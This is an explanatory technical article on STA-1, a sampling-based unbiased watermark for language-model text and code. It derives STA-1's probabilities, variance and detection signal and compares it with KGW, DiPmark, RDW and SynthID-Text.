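# STA-1: an unbiased watermark for low-entropy text and code

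## Watermarking generated text, and why code is hard to mark

STA-1 (Sampling One Then Accepting) is a method for watermarking text from a large language model. It leaves a statistical trace that readers cannot see but that the holder of a secret key can test for. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Watermarking Large Language Models*, with particular attention to text in which the model has little freedom of choice, such as computer code. The five authors, at the University of Delaware and the University of Hong Kong, released the first preprint in May 2024. After three preprint versions under two titles, the paper appeared under a third title in the proceedings of the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna.

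Teachers and moderators need to identify machine-written text to enforce rules on its use, and model providers would like to keep their own output out of the next model's training data. With code, there are also disputes over licences and plagiarism, and the spread of machine-written malware. Classifiers trained to guess a text's origin from its style have a poor record. OpenAI withdrew its own after six months because of low accuracy (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023, *Who Wrote this Code?*). A watermark requires the provider's cooperation while the model is writing, but the detector can then have a known rate of false alarms, whatever the style of the text.

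### Steering the draw with a key

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model reads the prompt and everything written so far and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $l_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

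The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts, most of them about equally good. A watermark replaces some of the randomness in the draw with pseudorandom numbers computed from a secret key. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can later recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them more closely than chance would explain.

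The best-known scheme of this kind, and the one on which STA-1 builds, comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Later papers call it KGW, after its first authors. For each new token it does the following:

1. It feeds the preceding token and the key into a hash function, which scrambles them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
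2. With that number as a seed, it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens (usually one half), and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
4. It applies softmax to the changed scores and draws the next token.

If $G$ is the green list and $R$ the red list, the new probability of token $k$ is

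$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{\,l_k + \delta\,\mathbf 1[k\in G]}}{\sum_{i\in R} e^{\,l_i} + \sum_{i\in G} e^{\,l_i+\delta}}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[k\in G]$ equals 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. In other words, every green token's weight grows by a factor of $e^\delta$, and the probabilities then shrink back so that they sum to one. There is also a "hard" version, which forbids red tokens altogether.

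Detection needs only the text and the key. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. In text written without knowledge of the lists, about a fraction γ of the tokens will be green. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, γ is one quarter and the marked passage has 36 tokens, so about 9 would be green by chance. The passage has 28 green tokens, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

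### Low entropy

Watermarking relies on the model having more than one plausible next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples in which the first few tokens almost completely determine the rest, the typing exercise "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the line of code `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`. When Mao and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B the fox sentence up to "lazy", it assigned "dog" a probability above 0.8.

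Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures how much choice there is among tokens, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, whereas a choice at 99 to 1 has about 0.08 bits. Low-entropy text is hard to watermark by any method, partly because a person and a machine will write the same thing. A watermark that creates a difference between them has to push the model towards tokens that do not fit the text.

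When one token is much more likely than the rest, the KGW watermark can be hard to detect and still change the model's output probabilities. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) considers a vocabulary of two tokens, *a* with probability 0.99 and *b* with probability 0.01. One is green and the other red, and the key is equally likely to colour them either way. With δ set to 2, a common value, KGW produces a green token about 53% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark, so this position provides almost no evidence of a watermark. If *a* and *b* were equally likely, the figure would be 88%. Averaged over the two colourings, KGW also raises the probability of *b* from 1% to about 3.5%.

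In prose, *b* might just be a slightly odd synonym, but in a program it may well be a bug. Lee and colleagues show a real case in which the model had just written `return` and the most likely next token was `sum`, which was correct. KGW happened to put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program broke.

Such slips add up over a whole program. Suppose a program consists of 57 tokens like the one in the two-token example, and any *b* ruins it. Its chance of coming out intact falls from 56% without the watermark to 13% with it. A wrong token is less likely to ruin a real program, and some choices, such as the names of variables, are free. But the length is realistic, since 57 tokens is the average for the human-written solutions in the three collections of programming problems that Lee and colleagues use. Short texts also make the watermark harder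 to detect, because a surplus of green tokens can be told apart from chance only when there are enough tokens.

The strength δ offers no way out. A large δ makes the mark visible to the detector and breaks programs, while a small one spares the programs and leaves too few extra green tokens to find. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the link between entropy and signal into a theorem. They use a variant that they call spike entropy,

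$$S(p,z)=\sum_k \frac{p_k}{1+z\,p_k}, \qquad z=\frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta-1)}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma}$$

which is small when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability. If its average over a text of $T$ tokens is at least $S^*$, then the expected number of green tokens is at least

$$\frac{\gamma e^\delta}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma}\; T\,S^*$$

When a single token has all the probability at every step, this bound equals $\gamma T$ for any δ, the same value that unmarked text gives.

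### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone on average

KGW changes what the model tends to write, as the two-token example shows: even averaged over all colourings, *a* ends up less likely than the model had it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, asked whether a watermark has to do this, and gave the alternative its name. Write $P_M(x \mid c)$ for the model's own probability of token $x$ after the context $c$ (the prompt and everything written so far), and $P_{M,w}(x \mid c; k)$ for the probability once a watermark with key $k$ has altered it. The watermark is unbiased if

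$$\mathbb E_{k}\big[P_{M,w}(x \mid c;\,k)\big] = P_M(x \mid c)$$

for every context, every token and every step, where the average runs over keys drawn at random. Wu and colleagues call much the same property "distribution-preserving", and others say "distortion-free".

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a service that hands out random bits. The key is a random bit, and the service outputs the key every time. A customer who doesn't know the key and asks only once can't tell the output from a fair coin flip. A customer who asks ten times will notice that all the answers are the same.

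In the example, the watermark preserves the probabilities only on average over keys. A provider normally works with one key, and under that key the probabilities must change for the watermark to be detectable. Preserving the probabilities of whole texts, rather than just single tokens, also requires the pseudorandom choices at different steps to be independent of one another. If the bit service used the same key at each step of a long string, it would produce only strings of all zeros or all ones. Hu and colleagues therefore switch the watermark off whenever the stretch of context that feeds the hash has already occurred. When the condition holds for whole texts, the average of any quality score over random keys is the same as it would be without the watermark.

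Their main scheme, γ-reweight (the name is unrelated to the size of the green list), lays all tokens along a line from 0 to 1 in an order that the key shuffles. Each token is as wide as its probability. The scheme discards the left half of the line and doubles the right half. Since a token is as likely to land on one side as on the other, its average probability stays the same. The drawback is that detection needs the prompt and the original model's token probabilities, because it compares the text's likelihood with and without the watermark. This is known as white-box detection.

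DiPmark, the method of Wu and colleagues, generalises γ-reweight. It discards a stretch of length α from the left end of the line, doubles a stretch of equal length at the right end, and leaves the middle unchanged. The parameter α ranges from 0 to one half, and at one half DiPmark is the same as γ-reweight. Its detector counts tokens from the later part of the shuffled order, much as KGW counts green ones, and needs neither the model nor the prompt.

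*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method, which Mao and colleagues abbreviate as RDW. The key is a long sequence of random numbers, each of which determines one token. In the simpler version, the tokens are arranged along a line in shuffled order, and the model writes the one the number falls on. To detect the mark, a program slides the text along the key sequence to find the best match, then repeats the search with many fresh random sequences to see how unusual that match is. Detection needs neither the model nor the prompt, and the matching tolerates cuts and edits. But the computation for a single search grows with the length of the text times the length of the key, and the repetitions multiply it.

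SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, draws $2^m$ candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs them through a knockout tournament of $m$ rounds. In each round, a different key-dependent random function determines which candidates advance. Mao and colleagues class it as unbiased but criticize the amount of computation it needs for local use and its weakness against heavy paraphrasing.

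Two other methods modify KGW to account for entropy but keep its bias. SWEET, by Lee and colleagues, adds δ only at steps where the entropy exceeds a threshold, and its detector counts only the tokens at those steps. Forced tokens are therefore left unchanged and don't dilute the count. EWD, published by Yijian Lu and colleagues in 2024, generates text the same way as KGW, but its detector gives each token more weight the higher the entropy at its position. Both detectors have to run a language model over the text to compute the entropies, although Lee and colleagues report that SWEET still works with a smaller stand-in model, or without the prompt.

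### The gap

Mao and colleagues list six properties a watermark should have. Generation should be unbiased and "low-risk". Detection should need no prompt or white-box model, have a mathematical bound on the share of marked texts it misses, run fast, and withstand attempts to remove the watermark. They compare eight earlier methods, including all those above (counting γ-reweight and its sister scheme as one), and credit none with more than four of the six properties. Another author might have weighted the properties differently.

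"Low-risk" is the unusual item. Mao and colleagues use it for an unbiased watermark that keeps the probability of the obvious token from varying much as the key changes. They object to the claim that an unbiased watermark cannot harm quality, because being unbiased on average over keys does not guarantee quality under the particular key in use. In the earlier example, where "dog" has probability 0.8, about four in five of RDW's random numbers give "dog". The rest rule it out completely, so redrawing with the same number never produces it. This does little harm to the last word of a typing exercise, but a program may have no acceptable second choice. Low risk is defined only for unbiased watermarks, so it is not really a basis for comparison with KGW and its descendants.

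No earlier unbiased scheme both altered near-certain tokens only a little and kept KGW's detector, which needs little compute. STA-1 uses KGW's green and red lists and its count of green tokens, and changes only how each token is sampled. It samples a token from the model's own probabilities and keeps it if it is green. If the token is red, STA-1 samples once more and keeps the new token, whichever colour it is.

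## What is proved about generation: unbiased on average, with limits

### The algorithm and its probabilities

Like KGW, STA-1 makes its green and red lists from a hash of the key and the last token. It then draws a token and keeps it if it is green. If the token is red, STA-1 draws again and keeps the second token, whatever its colour. Both draws use the model's unaltered probabilities.

The key fixes only the lists, and the draws use fresh randomness, so the same prompt and key can still produce many different texts. The second draw takes almost no extra compute because the model doesn't have to run again.

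Write $p(x)$ for the model's probability of token $x$, and $R$ for the total probability of all red tokens. A green token can come out on the first draw, or on the second, which takes place with probability $R$. A red token can come out only on the second. The altered probability $q(x)$ is therefore

$$q(x)=\begin{cases} p(x)\,(1+R) & x \text{ green}\\ p(x)\,R & x \text{ red}\end{cases}$$

The proof of unbiasedness in Mao and colleagues treats the two colours separately and averages over rearrangements of the other tokens, but a shorter argument is enough. Both cases fit the formula $q(x)=p(x)\,(g+R)$, where $g$ is 1 if $x$ is green and 0 if it is red. Over random keys, $x$ is green with probability γ, so $g$ averages γ. Every token is red with probability $1-\gamma$, so $R$ averages $1-\gamma$. This gives

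$$\mathbb E[q(x)] = p(x)\,\big(\gamma + 1-\gamma\big) = p(x)$$

The colour of $x$ also affects $R$, but this doesn't matter because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other. The result holds for any γ and any set of token probabilities.

For example, a model might give "dog" a probability of 0.80 after "the lazy", with the other 0.20 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary and γ equal to one half. If "dog" is green, the red tokens have a total probability $R$ of about 0.10, and the probability of "dog" rises to 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88. If "dog" is red, $R$ is about 0.90 and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.72. The mean is 0.80, the same as the original probability.

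For comparison, KGW's formula with δ = 2 gives "dog" a probability of about 0.88 if it is green and 0.49 if it is red, with a mean of 0.68. (These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published result.) The two methods give almost the same result when "dog" is green, but when it is red, KGW makes the wrong word slightly more likely than the right one.

### How much the probability varies with the key

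RDW, DiPmark and γ-reweight also have a mean of 0.80 here, so unbiasedness alone doesn't distinguish STA-1 from them. Mao and colleagues compare the methods by how much the most likely token's probability after watermarking varies over random keys. They prove that this variance is lowest for STA-1, higher for DiPmark and γ-reweight, which tie, and highest for RDW. In the table, $p$ is the model's probability for the most likely token, and the formulas leave out factors that are close to 1 for a large vocabulary.

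| Method | Variance over keys | What a probability of 0.80 becomes | Variance at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA-1 | $\gamma(1-\gamma)\,p^2(1-p)^2$ | 0.72 or 0.88 (γ = 0.5) | 0.0064 |
| DiPmark, γ-reweight | $(1-p)^2/3$ | anything from 0.60 to 1 | 0.013 |
| RDW | $p(1-p)$ | 0 or 1 | 0.16 |

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that a single token dominates and all the others share the remaining probability equally. Real code often has one plausible alternative instead, such as `mean` versus `sum`. If that alternative has all of the remaining 0.20 probability, a direct calculation gives variances of 0.0128 for STA-1, 0.04 for γ-reweight and still 0.16 for RDW, so the ranking doesn't change.

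The other assumption, $p \ge 1-\alpha$, matters more. It limits the theorem to settings of DiPmark's parameter α that are at least as large as the probability left over for the other tokens. Below that threshold, DiPmark can have lower variance than STA-1. With α = 0.1, it moves the probability of "dog" only between 0.70 and 0.90, a variance of 0.0033, about half that of STA-1. Mao and colleagues tested α at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, all of which satisfy the condition when p = 0.80.

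### Whether variance is a risk

Mao and colleagues call this variance "risk" and justify the term by comparing two lotteries. One costs nothing with probability 0.8 and $1,000 with probability 0.2. The other costs $100 or $300 with equal probability. The average loss is $200 in both, but a cautious person prefers the second. The first lottery stands for a watermark that, like RDW, makes "dog" either certain or impossible. The second stands for one that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 under half of the keys and 0.7 under the other half.

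This comparison fails for a single output. The text either has the right word or it doesn't, so a $100 loss can't occur. Instead, the second watermark gives the user either a 10% or a 30% chance of losing the full $1,000, with the two equally likely. Overall, that is a 20% chance of losing $1,000, the same as in the first lottery. Under a fresh key, every unbiased watermark gives the wrong word exactly the chance the model gave it, so even the most cautious user has no reason to prefer one to another.

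Variance matters when the same random choices recur. STA-1's lists depend only on the key and the last token, so under one key the lists are the same after every "(". Suppose a program needs the same token after "(" in ten places, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.80 each time. Without a watermark, the model makes two errors on average. Under STA-1, the expected number of errors is 1.2 if the token is green and 2.8 if it is red. If γ-reweight kept the same shuffle in all ten places, the expected number could be anywhere from 0 to 4. If RDW used the same random number each time, all ten tokens would be right or all ten would be wrong.

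The same goes for retries. If three attempts at a program each depend on one such token, all three fail with probability 0.8% without a watermark, 1.2% under STA-1, 1.6% under γ-reweight with a repeated shuffle, and 20% under RDW with a repeated number. So low variance is worth having, although the lotteries don't explain why. It makes a user who tries again less likely to run into the same mistake, though it doesn't make mistakes rarer on average.

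### From single tokens to whole texts

Reusing the lists also limits the guarantee. The proof averages over all keys at one step, as if the key were independent of the text so far, but the same key helped shape that text. If a certain token followed "(" earlier in the program, that is mild evidence that the token is green after "(", and the keys that fit this evidence make the token more likely to follow "(" again.

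The effect appears with just two such places. The model gets each right with probability 0.80, so it gets both right with probability 0.64. Averaged over keys, STA-1 gets both right with probability $(0.88^2+0.72^2)/2 = 0.6464$. The excess of 0.0064 is the variance from the table, because the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance. Over ten places, the probability of getting all of them right rises from 11% without the watermark to 16% with it. The bias happens to favour a correct program in this example, but it changes the probability of the whole text by almost half, even though each step is unbiased on its own.

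Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) give these guarantees separate names in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the paper that introduced SynthID-Text. The weakest, which STA-1 has, is single-token non-distortion. Stronger versions preserve the average probability of a whole text, or of several texts together. They also warn that a watermark which keeps reusing the same random choices can make a model repeat itself in loops.

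One remedy, from Hu and colleagues, is to switch the watermark off at repeated contexts. Mao and colleagues mention it among their limitations, under the name "context code history", as a possible way to extend their result to whole sequences. With STA-1, it would leave much of a program unmarked, because the context is a single token and programs are full of repeated brackets, commas and line breaks. SynthID-Text hashes the last four tokens, which repeat far less often. But a longer context makes the mark easier to damage. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* that changing one token spoils the random choices at every later position whose context includes it.

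### Repeated prompts under one key

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly under a fixed key. Mao and colleagues' claim that an unbiased watermark makes it "impossible to discern between watermarked and unwatermarked text" is therefore too strong for any method.

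Since a watermark is detectable only if it changes the probabilities under the key in use, the marked and unmarked distributions, call them $P$ and $Q$, must differ for some keys. The proof measures their overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

$$BC(P,Q)=\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and smaller otherwise. For $m$ independent outputs the overlap is $BC^m$, which shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. With enough outputs, anyone who can compare them with the unmarked model will see the difference.

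In the "dog" example, suppose an observer records only whether the next word is "dog". For one output, the overlap between probabilities of 0.80 and 0.88 is about 0.994, so the two are almost indistinguishable. After 500 outputs, the overlap is below 0.05.

The theorem assumes that the outputs are independent and that the watermark treats them all alike. Dathathri and colleagues describe a method that avoids these assumptions. It stores the contexts it marked in the last $K$ responses and leaves them unmarked when they recur. This preserves the average joint probability of $K$ texts, but later answers to a repeated prompt carry less of the watermark. In most of their experiments, the method stores contexts for only one response, so it does not preserve the joint probability across repeated prompts.

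### One round of SynthID-Text's tournament

With γ at one half, STA-1 is the same as a single round of SynthID-Text's tournament, except for how the lists are made. In such a round, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and a pseudorandom function gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

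Tokens with a score of 1 are called green here, and the others red. If one candidate is green and the other is red, both the tournament and STA-1 choose the green one. If both have the same colour, the tournament picks one at random, while STA-1 takes the first if they are green and the second if they are red. This difference doesn't affect the probabilities, because the two candidates are independent draws from the same distribution.

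The published formula agrees. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, and Feng and colleagues both give the probabilities after one round in closed form:

$$q(x)=p(x)\,\Big(1+g(x)-\sum_y p(y)\,g(y)\Big)$$

The sum is the total green probability, $1-R$. Setting $g(x)=1$ gives $p(x)(1+R)$, and setting $g(x)=0$ gives $p(x)R$, which are the two cases of STA-1. As a further check, *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the expected share of green tokens after one SynthID round, and it equals the lower bound that Mao and colleagues derive for STA-1 at γ = 0.5. The match follows from these formulas, but Gloaguen and colleagues do not cite STA-1, and Chen and colleagues list it as a separate method.

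The two methods still differ in how they choose green tokens. SynthID-Text colours each token with its own pseudorandom coin toss, so the number of green tokens varies slightly, whereas STA-1 makes exactly half the vocabulary green. This difference hardly matters in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The longer context and the number of rounds matter more. SynthID-Text normally runs 30 rounds, each using new scores and starting with the probabilities from the previous round.

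The connection gives STA-1 a property that its own paper doesn't claim. Gloaguen and colleagues treat watermarking as a trade-off in which the designer wants the highest-scoring tokens but must limit how far the probabilities move. They show that one tournament round is the best solution when the limit applies to the chi-squared distance,

$$\chi^2(q,p)=\sum_x \frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}$$

For a given green list, no other way of changing the probabilities yields more green tokens at the same chi-squared distance. This limit holds under each key separately. Gloaguen and colleagues also prove that if a designer limits only the average over keys, and the scores vary continuously, the strongest watermark always gives the same text for the same prompt. This result is a better argument for low variance than the lotteries, because it concerns how much variety a user sees under the key in use.

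Further tournament rounds strengthen the watermark but reduce this advantage. Each round raises or lowers the probability of "dog" again, and after enough rounds it is close to 0 or 1. Its variance then approaches 0.16, the value for RDW.

SynthID-Text can use a closed form instead of drawing the $2^m$ candidates that Mao and colleagues object to. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection and puts the number at $2^{30}$ draws, more than a billion, for every token. The closed form replaces these draws with 30 passes over the vocabulary, or about 1.5 million small updates for a vocabulary of 50,000. Dathathri and colleagues measured the delay on Gemma 7B-IT, a Google model with about seven billion parameters. Thirty rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%, against 0.28% for KGW's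 sampling. The overhead does not shrink with the model, so it could matter more for a very small model on a personal computer. STA-1 is still simpler, but the difference in computation is far smaller than $2^m$ suggests.

### STA-M: more redraws, and a bias

STA-1 redraws only once, which limits how many green tokens it can produce, so Mao and colleagues offer a stronger variant, STA-M (Sampling M Then Accepting). At each step it computes the entropy of the model's probabilities and behaves like STA-1 if the entropy is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it redraws until it gets a green token, up to $M$ times, and keeps the last draw whatever its colour. The idea is that a high-entropy step has many acceptable tokens, so favouring green ones there should do little harm.

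STA-M is biased when $M$ is 2 or more. At a high-entropy step, a green token's probability becomes $p(x)(1+R+R^2+\dots+R^M)$ and a red token's becomes $p(x)R^M$, where $R$ is the total probability of the red list. With one redraw, the formula contains only $R$ and the colour of $x$, which are simple to average. With more redraws, it also contains powers of $R$ and products of $R$ with the colour of $x$. When a likely token is green, less probability is left for the red list, so $R$ tends to be small when redraws would favour that token.

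Mao and colleagues prove the bias with a vocabulary of four tokens, which have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12. Two tokens are green and two red, which allows six equally likely colourings. Averaging their formula over the six gives the following for the most likely token:

| Redraws allowed | Average probability of the most likely token |
|---|---|
| 1 (STA-1) | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.442 |
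| 16 | 0.390 |

Most of the lost probability goes to the two rare tokens. With 16 redraws, the probability of each rises from 0.083 to about 0.137. With no limit on redraws, red tokens would never appear, and STA-M would become the hard version of KGW at these steps.

A high-entropy step of STA-M gives the same probabilities as one SynthID-Text tournament round with $M+1$ candidates instead of two, because in both cases the result is red only if every draw is red. Dathathri and colleagues offer rounds with more than two candidates as a stronger setting of SynthID-Text, and prove that this setting distorts the model's token probabilities.

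## What is proved about detection: no model needed, but little signal in code

### Counting green tokens

STA-1 changes only how KGW samples a token, so it can use KGW's detector unchanged. The detector splits the text into $T$ tokens with the model's tokeniser, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It then turns the count, $N_g$, into a z-score:

$$z=\frac{N_g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

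The z-score $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the average for unmarked text. The detector flags the text if $z$ is above a threshold $\tilde z$. With 200 tokens and γ at one half, unmarked text has 100 green tokens on average and a standard deviation of about 7, so a threshold of 2 means at least 115 green tokens. About 2.3% of unmarked texts exceed this threshold by chance.

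Mao and colleagues wrongly describe a score above 2 as more than 97.7% confidence that the text is watermarked. If 10 essays out of 1,000 are watermarked, the other 990 produce about 23 false alarms, so even a detector that catches all 10 is wrong about most of the essays it flags.

The detector needs the key, the hash rule, the tokeniser and γ. It doesn't need the model, the prompt or any token probabilities. (The green list for the very first token depends on the end of the prompt, so without the prompt the count starts at the second token.)

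Running the test still requires the key and the hash function. Mao and colleagues warn that both must stay secret, because someone who has them could remove the mark or add it to text the model didn't generate. A teacher who wants to check an essay therefore has to send it to the provider, or to someone the provider trusts with the key.

### With the model or without it

The original detector for γ-reweight is white-box. For each token, Hu and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the watermark and its probability without it, and add up the results:

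$$S=\sum_t \log\frac{P_{M,w}(x_t\mid c_t;\,k)}{P_M(x_t\mid c_t)}$$

The detector needs the prompt and the model, but using them gives it a lot of power. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate distinguishes the two distributions better.

A single edit can also ruin the score. γ-reweight gives some tokens zero probability, and if one of them ends up in the text, $S$ becomes minus infinity regardless of the other tokens. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a softened score that allows the text to differ somewhat from what the watermarked model would generate.

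Detecting STA-1's watermark requires neither the model nor the prompt. Most of its rivals share this advantage, including KGW, DiPmark, RDW and the method in *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). Even γ-reweight can be detected this way, because DiPmark's count works on γ-reweight's output, and Mao and colleagues use that count for it in their experiments.

STA-1's detector does not need a language model. The detectors for the two methods designed for low entropy, SWEET (Lee and colleagues) and EWD (*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, 2024), need one to calculate the entropies.

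Another advantage of a plain count is that its behaviour on unmarked text is known in advance. Each token is green with probability γ over random keys, whoever wrote the text. *OpenStamp* (2026), a watermark for models with downloadable weights, uses a likelihood ratio that works without the prompt. However, its typical score on unmarked text varies with the text's source, so no single threshold has a known rate of false alarms.

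### How much signal a token carries

The expected share of green tokens follows from a short argument. Averaged over keys, STA-1's first draw is green with probability γ. The second draw adds a green token only when the first was red and the second is green, so the two draws must be different tokens. Two independent draws from the model's probabilities differ with probability

$$\text{Gini}=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

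which is the Gini index. Given that they differ, the first is red and the second green with probability about $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$\text{expected green share}\;\ge\;\gamma+\gamma(1-\gamma)\,\text{Gini}$$

Mao and colleagues give a longer proof of the same bound. It is an inequality only because knowing that one token is red makes any other token slightly more likely to be green. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two sides are nearly equal.

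Putting this share into the z-score gives an expected value of about

$$\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}\;\text{Gini}$$

where Gini now stands for the average over the text. The square root is largest at γ = 0.5, so an even split of the vocabulary suits STA-1 best. The Gini index is always below 1, so with an even split the expected green share can't exceed three quarters, even in the freest prose.

The table gives some cases for γ = 0.5, which I calculated from the formula; Mao and colleagues don't report them. A Gini index of 0.36 corresponds to the "dog" example, where one token has probability 0.80 and the rest is spread thinly over other tokens. The length of 57 tokens is the average for the human-written solutions mentioned earlier.

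| Average Gini index | Expected green share | Expected z, 57 tokens | Expected z, 200 tokens | Tokens for an expected z of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1,600 |
| 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 20 |

The required length grows with the inverse square of the Gini index, so code with one-fifth the Gini index needs 25 times as many tokens. Even when the text is long enough for an expected z of 2, a detector with a threshold of 2 would miss about half of the marked texts.

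KGW gives a stronger detection signal from the same number of tokens. In the "dog" example with δ = 2, its formula gives an average green share of about 0.72, compared with 0.59 for STA-1, so an expected z of 2 takes about 21 such tokens instead of 123. However, KGW is biased and makes "dog" less likely on average.

### The bound on missed texts

The expected z doesn't say how often the detector misses a marked text, because the count varies around its mean. Mao and colleagues bound the miss rate with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity falls far below its mean, given only its variance. Write $\underline E$ for the lower bound on the expected number of green tokens and $\overline V$ for an upper bound on the variance. Then

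$$\text{miss rate}\;\le\;\frac{\overline V}{\overline V+\big(\underline E-\gamma T-\tilde z\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}\big)^2}$$

Let $s$ be the guaranteed green share from the previous formula. Then $\underline E = sT$ and $\overline V = s(1-s)T$. The variance bound requires $s \ge 1/2$, which always holds when $\gamma \ge 1/2$.

The result also has a condition:

$$\text{Gini} > \frac{\tilde z}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

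In other words, the guaranteed average count must be above the threshold. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the Gini index must exceed 0.28 for 200 tokens and 0.53 for 57 tokens.

At a Gini index of 0.5 and 200 tokens, the mean number of green tokens is guaranteed to be at least 125, the threshold is about 114 and the variance bound is about 47. Cantelli's inequality then limits the miss rate to at most 29%. This bound is loose because it holds for any shape of distribution. If the count were roughly normal, as it would be with independent steps, the detector would miss only about 6%. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 5% takes about 620 tokens.

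When the Gini index barely meets the condition, the bound is nearly useless (at 0.3, it is 98%). Near-deterministic code doesn't meet the condition, so it has no guarantee. With a Gini index of 0.1 and 200 tokens, the normal approximation suggests that the detector would miss about nine in ten marked programs.

The Gini index depends on the model's probabilities at every step, so computing the guarantee for a particular text requires the model and the prompt. Someone who has only the text and the key can run the test but can't tell whether a low score means the text is unmarked or too predictable to judge. A provider could measure the Gini index on typical output in advance, but the guarantee would then apply to typical texts and not to the one being tested.

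### Repeated tokens

The proof of the variance bound treats the colours at different steps as independent, but in code they often aren't. A token's colour depends only on the key, the token itself and the one before it. If a program contains the pair `):` ten times, the colon is therefore green all ten times or red all ten times, and the ten occurrences provide only as much information as one.

Repetition can also raise the false-alarm rate. In an extreme case, an unmarked program of 200 tokens consists of 40 different pairs, each occurring five times. The average count is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 7 to about 16, and the chance of a z-score above 2 rises from 2.3% to about 19%. If the variance of marked text grew by the same factor of five, the 29% bound on misses would rise to 67%.

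Wu and colleagues ran the z-test on 500 unmarked texts with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, and it flagged 12 instead of the expected 5. They attribute the excess to the normal approximation behind the z-score. But with γ at one half and texts of 100 tokens or more, the approximation would account for at most one or two of the extra alarms. Repeated pairs seem a more likely cause.

If the detector counts each distinct pair only once, the false-alarm rate returns to about its nominal level, but in the example above this leaves 40 of the 200 tokens to test.

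### Weighting tokens by what they reveal

The plain count gives every green token the same weight, although some are much better evidence of a watermark than others. If "dog" has probability 0.80 and is red, a green token at that position is unlikely without the watermark and more likely with it. If "dog" is green, a green token there is almost no evidence, because it was likely even without the watermark.

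Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector*, build a detector on this observation. Like the detector for γ-reweight, it adds up log-likelihood ratios, but for text marked with KGW or SWEET. In the "dog" example with δ = 2, a green token scores about +1.5 if "dog" is red and +0.1 if "dog" is green. SWEET and EWD weight both cases equally because the entropy is the same, and when the entropy is low they largely ignore both.

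Huang and colleagues tested their detector on Python programs that StarCoder2-7B, a code model, wrote for the HumanEval problems with KGW's watermark on. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new detector caught 64% of the marked programs, compared with 45% for EWD and 11% for the plain count. When they replaced the original prompts with a generic one, the figures fell to 30%, 25% and 10%. Much of the advantage therefore depends on knowing the prompt, which the provider may have kept but a third party checking a code repository usually lacks. Huang and colleagues also prove that their detector is optimal if unmarked text follows the model's probabilities, which they acknowledge human code does only roughly.

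They didn't test STA-1, but the same idea carries over. Let each green token add the total probability of the red list at its position, and each red token subtract the total probability of the green list. If unmarked code resembles the model's own output and the steps are independent, the expected score, in standard deviations, is

$$\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T\,\text{Gini}}$$

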